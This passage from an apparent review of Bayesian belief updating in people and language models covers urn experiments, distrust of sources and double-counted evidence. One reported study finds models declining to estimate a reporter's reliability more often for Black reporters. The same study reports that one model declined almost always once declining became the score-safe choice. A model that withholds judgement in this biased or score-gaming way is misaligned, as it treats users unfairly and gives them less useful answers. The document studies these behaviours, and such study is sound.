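Imran and colleagues found that models updated too little, and Akke and colleagues found that they updated too much, but their experiments differed in almost every way. One team tested small models with no instruction training and read their beliefs from token probabilities. The other tested some of the best models of early 2026, with reasoning switched on, and used a judge to interpret their beliefs from long texts. Both methods can distort the scale. The strength of the evidence may also matter, because people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A few noisy laboratory results are weak evidence about a space of up to 159,129 candidates, but nobody has measured whether the phrases about novelists were strong enough evidence to explain the underreaction.

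Both results could describe the same subject. The subject in the last row of the table of urn subjects gives half weight to both the evidence and the prior. If the priors were unrelated to the evidence, this subject's gradient would be 0.5, which Imran and colleagues would report as moving too little. But the subject's average belief falls from 70% to 62%, and movement exceeds uncertainty reduction, which Akke and colleagues would report as overreaction. The gradient reflects how much the subject responds to the evidence, while excess movement also reflects how much of the prior the subject loses. This combination is plausible because both weights are below 1 in Benjamin's pooled estimates for people. Running both tests on the same model and questions would show whether language models show it too.

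Akke and colleagues favour a simpler explanation for the contrast between entrenchment and overreaction. Models may update too little when they reason without new data, and too much when new data appear in the prompt.

### Coherent and wrong

A subject can pass all of these tests and still give wrong answers. For example, a person might have the two urns backwards and believe that the "mostly red" urn produces red chips only 30% of the time. After eight red and four blue chips, this person puts the probability of the mostly red urn at 3%, when the correct answer is 97%. The answer follows from the person's own prior and likelihoods, so the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient and the gradient are both 1. The martingale tests don't detect the error either. When the urns are equally likely, the person's belief is always 100% minus the correct one, so the direction of its next change is no easier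 to predict than that of the correct belief.

The mistake becomes apparent only when the experimenter reveals the urn and the belief jumps from 3% to 100%. That is a movement of 0.94, but it reduces uncertainty by only 0.03. One such jump could be bad luck, but a Bayesian with the right likelihoods would rarely make one. Augenblick and Rabin therefore recommend adding the true outcome to the end of the series whenever it is known.

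Estimates can also be well calibrated when the updating is poor. Someone who considers only the latest chip will put the chance that the urn is mostly red at 70% after every red chip and 30% after every blue one. When this person says 70%, the urn is mostly red 70% of the time, so the estimates are well calibrated. But they keep swinging between 30% and 70% for as long as the draws continue, and never get closer to certainty.

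## Second-hand and shared evidence: when a smaller update is the right one

In an urn experiment, a language model reads a sentence about the chip that was drawn. Bayes' rule doesn't specify whether the evidence is the chip or the sentence. A model that updates correctly on the sentence can appear to underinfer if its answer is scored as though it had seen the chip.

Suppose someone draws one chip from one of Edwards's urns, which are equally likely. A subject who sees that the chip is red should put the probability of the mostly red urn at 70%. If the subject instead hears only a report of the colour that is right 80% of the time, the update should be smaller. The mostly red urn can produce a report of "red" through a red chip and a true report (0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56) or a blue chip and a false one (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06), for a total of 0.62. The total for the mostly blue urn is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 ×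 0.2, or 0.38. The report's likelihood ratio is therefore 0.62/0.38, or 1.63, and the correct probability of the mostly red urn is 62%.

An experimenter who expects 70% will record an error. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio, 1.63, is 0.58 times the logarithm of 7/3, so this perfect Bayesian gets an evidence weight c of 0.58. Benjamin's pooled estimate of c for people after a single draw was 0.70, the same as for a perfect Bayesian who thought the reports were right 86% of the time.

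In general, if the majority colour makes up a share p of each urn and reports are right with probability q, then

probability of a red report from the mostly red urn = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1)

and the probability from the other urn is 1 minus this. The formula also shows how to tell a doubter from someone who trusts the report but underweights all evidence. The two agree with 70/30 urns and come apart when the urns are more extreme:

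| Urns | Full trust, c = 1 | Report right 80% of the time | Full trust, c = 0.58 | Doubter's apparent c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 60% | 56% | 56% | 0.59 |
| 70/30 | 70% | 62% | 62% | 0.58 |
| 90/10 | 90% | 74% | 78% | 0.48 |
| 99/1 | 99% | 79% | 93% | 0.29 |

When the urns are equally likely, a single report can never make the doubter more than 80% sure, however different the urns are.

### Did people distrust the experimenter?

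Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010), in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism*, argue that people in the poker-chip experiments may have discounted the evidence in this way, and had some reason to. Draws in the classic experiments were often not random. An experimenter could recognise a chip's colour by touch and move on to another chip if the plan required the other colour. Corner and colleagues therefore treat the chip a participant sees as a partly reliable experimenter's report of what a random draw would have produced.

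They simulated a participant who sees ten red chips in a row and treats each one as a report with 60% accuracy. The majority colour made up 60% of the bag in one version and 70% in the other. The simulated participant underinferred in both. The underinference was greater with the 70% bag, and the accuracy ratio was the same after every chip. Phillips and Edwards had reported both patterns in 1966. But the simulated difference between the bags is tiny, since the formula above gives a c of 0.20 for the 60% bag and 0.19 for the 70% bag.

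Corner and colleagues claim only that people in a laboratory don't take everything at face value by default, not that participants actively suspected a trick. They also admit that their model assumes a series of independent slips, which a planned sequence of chips is not. To test the idea, they suggest letting participants draw the chips themselves, which had reduced base-rate neglect when Gigerenzer and colleagues tried it with personality sketches.

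The wider data only partly fit this account. If each chip is separately unreliable, c should be the same for thirty chips as for three, but people's c falls as the sample grows. A single doubt about the whole session explains this better, because with more chips the answer depends more on whether the session was honest. For example, someone might think there is an 80% chance that the draws are honest and a 20% chance that each colour is decided by a coin toss. With Edwards's urns, this person's c is 0.78 after one red chip, 0.57 after eight red and four blue, and 0.27 after forty red and twenty blue.

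Even this version requires implausibly strong doubt to explain the most extreme results. In Kahneman and Tversky's problem with the card decks, the median answer was 68% after four *a*s and two *b*s, which fits someone who was initially 63% sure that the draws were honest. The median of 70% after forty *a*s and twenty *b*s fits only someone who was initially about 4% sure of this. The problems were also hypothetical, so no experimenter was handling cards.

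Doubt about the report also can't explain why people update too much on weak evidence, as they did in the card experiment by Augenblick and colleagues. An unreliable report of a card is always weaker evidence than the card itself, and the doubter's c never exceeds 2q − 1, which is 0.6 for reports that are right 80% of the time. Distrust probably did lower c in some of the older experiments, along with the other causes of underinference.

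### A test that separates doubt from error

Almost any wrong answer can look rational if we are free to choose what the subject doubts. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, therefore ask what behaviour would reveal a Bayesian who doubts the stated set-up. In their model, the subject assigns probability τ to the evidence coming from the process the experimenter described and 1 − τ to it coming from some other process, then applies Bayes' rule to the mixture of the two.

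Such a subject reacts differently to rare and common signals even when their likelihood ratios are the same. Suppose one light flashes 70% of the time if the mostly red urn is in use and 30% of the time if it isn't, while a second light flashes 7% and 3% of the time in the same two cases. A flash from either light has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, so it should raise a fully trusting subject's belief that the mostly red urn is in use from 50% to 70%. Grether's rule also treats the two flashes alike, whatever the value of c.

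A subject might instead be only 80% sure that each light works as described, and think that a faulty light would flash half the time whichever urn is in use. For the first light, the probabilities of a flash become 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66 and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.34, so the answer is 66%. For the second, they are 0.156 and 0.124, so the answer is 56%. A flash from a light that should hardly ever flash is mainly a sign that the light is faulty. Noor and Yang make the same point with a text message asking for money. The message is more likely to be a scam if it seems to come from an acquaintance than from a relative, because acquaintances seldom ask for money.

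A subject who suspects an uninformative process, like the faulty light, always updates less than the stated process warrants, while one who suspects a process more informative than the stated one can update too much. Doubt can also favour existing beliefs. When the stated process is more accurate than the suspected one, the subject expects it to produce evidence against a strong belief less often. Such evidence therefore lowers the subject's trust in the stated process and counts for less.

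Noor and Yang cite a 2026 experiment by Hu in which 95% of subjects behaved as though they weren't fully confident in the process described to them. Most studies of urns and language models can't detect such doubt, because they never present the same likelihood ratio with both a common and a rare signal.

### The same report from different people

Prompts often don't state how reliable a source is, so a model has to estimate it. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* measures that estimate with the simulated reporter described earlier, who is accurate 80% of the time, though the prompt doesn't say so. The versions of the prompt differed only in a short description of the reporter, such as "a Black male professor", "a French participant" or "another participant, who is left-handed".

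The experiment covered 22 descriptions and six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, four of them at both low and high reasoning effort. This made ten configurations, each run for 30 sessions per description, for a total of 6,600 sessions. All configurations used the same urns, chips and reports. The model first calculated the probability of the urn from its own chip, then estimated the reporter's reliability and explained the estimate, then combined the two.

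These steps separate the model's judgement of the reporter's reliability from its arithmetic. In nine of the ten configurations, the final probability followed from the model's own reliability estimate to within rounding. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose final answers were clearly off in 20% of sessions.

The estimates themselves varied widely. Many were exactly 50%, which makes a report worthless, and almost none were between 50% and 60%. The experiment counts an estimate of exactly 50% as declining to judge the reporter. The table compares Black and white reporters with otherwise matching descriptions:

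| Configuration | Declined: Black | Declined: white | Reliability if judged: Black | Reliability if judged: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high effort | 46% | 9% | 85% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low effort | 35% | 47% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% | 93% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 39% | 29% | 78% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0% | 0% | 91% | 86% |

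The gaps in decline rates for Haiku and Sonnet were not statistically significant. Claude Fable 5.1 is missing from the table because a safety filter stopped 54% of its sessions before it could answer (66% of those with a Black reporter and 41% of those with a white one).

The gap is large enough to change Luna's average answer. In the earlier example with two red chips and 70/30 urns, Luna stays at 70% if it declines to judge the reporter and otherwise goes to about 80%. At the rates in the table, its average answer is 76% with a Black reporter and 79% with a white one, and the correct answer is 79%. In terms of c, where the reported chip itself counts as 1, Luna gives the report an average weight of 0.37 from a Black reporter and 0.54 from a white one, and the correct weight is 0.58.

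Bayes' rule doesn't require a model to trust a stranger, and a cautious model could reasonably estimate a low reliability for everyone. The reporter also sounded unsure, adding "I'm not sure how much that tells us". But the reporter's race is no reason to lower the estimate. The simulated reporter was equally accurate under every description, and nothing in the prompt connected race with the ability or willingness to name a colour. To ignore race, a model should give the same estimate as it would without the description. An estimate of 50% treats a false report as just as likely as a true one, so it doesn't leave the reporter's reliability an open question. The prompt also gives no basis for Opus's higher trust in Black reporters.

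The models' explanations don't resolve the problem. Luna wrote that it would not adjust for a Black professor's race, gender or profession, noted that it had no information about the professor's honesty, and answered 50%. Opus also noted that it had no track record for a white participant, but it saw no reason to discount the report and answered 90%. How often explanations mentioned identity also varied with the wording of the description. When Luna declined to judge a "Black" reporter, its explanation mentioned identity 65% of the time. In the Spanish version, explanations mentioned it 70% of the time for *afrodescendiente* and never for *negro*.

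Warnings made the problem worse. A note that the reports "are not always accurate" raised Luna's rate of declining at low effort from 34% to 72% for Black reporters and from 13% to 37% for white ones. When told to treat the description as irrelevant, Luna declined between 63% and 93% of the time for every group, including reporters with no description.

Feedback worked much better. In another version, the reporter made twelve reports, and after each one the model learned whether it was true and received a score for its estimate of reliability. Luna began near 50% for everyone and reached 76% by the end, close to the result of the beta formula that starts with one imaginary true report and one imaginary false one. The gap between Black and white reporters fell below two percentage points by the last rounds in four of the five configurations. Scoring without feedback had the opposite effect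 on Luna, which then declined in 97% to 100% of first rounds. Declining is safe under the scoring rule, since an estimate of 50% earns 0.75 points whether the report is true or false.

### Several reports from one source

Even when a prompt states how accurate each report is, the correct update depends on whether the reports can be wrong for the same reason. Three witnesses who each saw a chip justify a larger update than three people who heard about it from the same witness. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) built a problem with an exact answer for cases between these two.

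The task is to estimate the probability that a hidden state is 1 rather than 0, with a prior of 25%, 50% or 75%. Two sources each have their own reading of the state, and each sends three reports. A report repeats its source's reading but sometimes flips it by mistake. Any single report is right 65% of the time. Shao and colleagues varied only how much of the error comes from the source's reading and how much from the individual reports. They measured the dependence between two reports from the same source as the correlation between whether one is correct and whether the other is.

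At a dependence of 0.3, for instance, a source's reading is right 74.9% of the time and each report flips it 19.9% of the time. All three reports say 1 with probability

0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.387

if the state is 1, and 0.135 if it is 0. The likelihood ratio is 2.87. One report on its own has a ratio of 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, and 1.86 raised to the power of 1.70 is 2.87. The three agreeing reports are therefore worth 1.70 independent ones.

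| Dependence | Worth of 2nd agreeing report | Worth of 3rd | Total for three | Probability of state 1, from a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 65% |

If an audit ignored the dependence, it would use 86% as the correct answer in every row, and a perfect Bayesian would get a c of 0.57, 0.42 or 0.33 in the last three rows.

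Shao and colleagues gave 2,976 such problems to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The prompt explained how the reports came about and gave all the relevant numbers. One version also included an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source and count it once. Developers use instructions like this to stop models from counting the same evidence twice.

Opus and Sol hardly needed the instruction. Without it, their answers were within 0.1 percentage points of the exact posterior in all but three of the 5,952 cases. With it, they followed the rule exactly, which made their answers much worse when the reports were independent. Suppose all six independent reports are 1 and the prior is 50%. The correct posterior is 98%, but the rule uses only two of the reports, which gives 78%. The rule can also discard the majority of a source's reports. If the first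 report is 0 and the next two are 1, it counts the source as evidence for 0. Across the independent cases, the instruction raised the average squared error of both models by 0.044, which corresponds to a typical error of 21 percentage points.

How much the instruction helped Haiku depended on how closely related the reports were. Without the instruction, Haiku gave three agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence, and counted them as 2.9 independent reports even when the second and third added no information.

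| Dependence | Squared error of the rule itself | Haiku without the instruction | Haiku with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.044 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

When given the instruction, Haiku had nearly the same error as the rule. The instruction therefore helped when the rule was more accurate than Haiku's own answers and hurt when it wasn't.

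Luna had the opposite problem. It ran with reasoning switched off and repeated the prior in more than half of its answers, with a c of about 0.28 across all problems. It rarely followed the instruction, but the average squared error of its answers to the independent cases still fell from 0.079 to 0.065. How well a model follows a rule for weighing evidence is therefore not a reliable sign of whether the rule improves its beliefs.

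A gentler note that warned against both overcounting and undercounting, without giving a formula, did almost no harm to any of the four models. In a separate test, Shao and colleagues replaced one report with a new report, an exact copy of an earlier report, or a paraphrase of an earlier report. Opus and Sol updated by the correct amount for new reports and treated paraphrases almost the same as exact copies, so they responded to a report's source rather than its wording.

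### What counts as a rational update

The simplest standard is to condition on the stated facts. If the prompt states that a red chip came out of a 70/30 urn, the answer is 70%, and a subject who allows for a dishonest draw has answered a different question. In one respect, this standard suits a language model better than a human participant. A person in a laboratory can suspect that the experimenter chose the chip deliberately, but in most prompts no physical draw takes place and the text is the whole set-up.

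The alternative is to condition on having been told those facts. This is closer to how people and models get evidence outside experiments, and it means the right answer depends on how the report came about. Suppose an assistant keeps drawing chips, putting each one back, until a red one appears and then announces "red". The assistant would eventually make that announcement with either urn, so the probability stays at 50%. Hearing "red" therefore supports a probability of 70% after one random draw, 62% after one draw and a report with 80% accuracy, and 50% after a search for a red chip. Noor and Yang add that the description of the experiment can be evidence about whether to trust the person who gives it. However, almost any answer can meet this standard without some account of what the subject suspects.

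Evidence can also be uncertain without anyone reporting it, as when a person glimpses a chip in poor light. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. The experience gives the colour a new probability, and the probability of the urn follows from it:

new P(urn) = P(urn given red) × new P(red) + P(urn given blue) × new P(blue)

Dietrich, List and Bradley (2012), in *A Joint Characterization of Belief Revision Rules*, distinguish Bayes' rule from Jeffrey's by what a person learns. Bayes' rule applies when someone learns that an event occurred, and Jeffrey's applies when they learn new probabilities for events. Suppose two urns are equally likely, one with 70% red balls and the other with 30%. If a glimpse of the drawn ball leaves someone 80% sure it is red, Jeffrey's rule gives the mostly red urn a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%. Bayes' rule gives the same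 probability after a report of red from a source that is 80% accurate.

The two can differ greatly when the priors are unequal. Suppose the urns are split 90 to 10 and the mostly red urn has a prior of only 1/10. The probability of drawing a red chip is then 18%. A report of red with 80% accuracy raises this to just 47%, and the probability of the mostly red urn becomes 24%. But if 80% is the probability that the chip was red after taking the prior into account, Jeffrey's rule gives a 40% probability for the mostly red urn. A prompt stating that the chip was "red (80% confidence)" could mean either.

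A subject might also update too little because exact calculation is beyond it. Suppose the log likelihood ratios in a set of problems vary around zero with variance V, and the subject can estimate each one only with a random error of variance N. The evidence weight that minimises the average squared error in log-odds is then

c = V / (V + N)

When there is as much noise as signal, the best c is 0.5. Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues (2024), in *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning*, similarly trace confirmation bias to a shortcut in an otherwise Bayesian calculation. An argument like this can justify the subject's method, but 50% is still the wrong amount of evidence to use, and anyone who relies on the answer is worse off for it.

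Experimenters often limit a language model's computation by forbidding written reasoning. Allowing the model to calculate first tests whether this limit explains a low c. If it does, c should rise towards 1, whereas doubt about a source may remain. In the reporter experiment, more reasoning made models decline to judge more often. Sonnet declined in 8% of cases overall at low effort and 23% at high effort, and the gap between Luna's rates for Black and white reporters grew from 21 to 39 percentage points.

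Different audits have assumed different standards:

| Experiment | What the model receives | What it must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues; Coda-Forno and colleagues | Draws stated as facts | Nothing but the calculation |
| Shao and colleagues | Reports with known accuracy and dependence | Nothing but the calculation |
| *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* | Its own chip and another person's report | The reporter's reliability |
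| Jhang | A new sentence, as fact or as something "someone said" | The strength of the evidence and the speaker's reliability |

Only the first two kinds have a single correct answer, so the smaller response to "someone said" in Jhang's experiment can't count as underinference.

A few sentences in the prompt can remove most of this ambiguity. If the draws are meant to be facts, the prompt should tell the model to treat them as accurate. If they are reports, it should state how often a report is wrong, whether errors are independent, and whether someone selected which draws to mention. It should also say whether a percentage describes the accuracy of the reporter or the final probability of the colour. Such details matter even to strong models. Given exact figures for dependence, Opus and Sol each came within 0.1 points of the full-information answer on all 998 problems. When Shao and colleagues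 replaced those figures with a verbal description, Opus came that close on only 319 problems and Sol on 435. Many of their other answers may have been reasonable, since the models no longer had the numbers used to calculate the full-information answer.

An experimenter who doesn't want to specify the reporter's reliability can ask the model to estimate it in a separate question. Suppose the model answers 62% in the single-chip problem. If it estimates the reporter's accuracy at 80%, its c is 0.58 when the chip's color is treated as certain, but 1 when the calculation allows for errors in the report. If it estimates the accuracy at 100%, it has underweighted the evidence.
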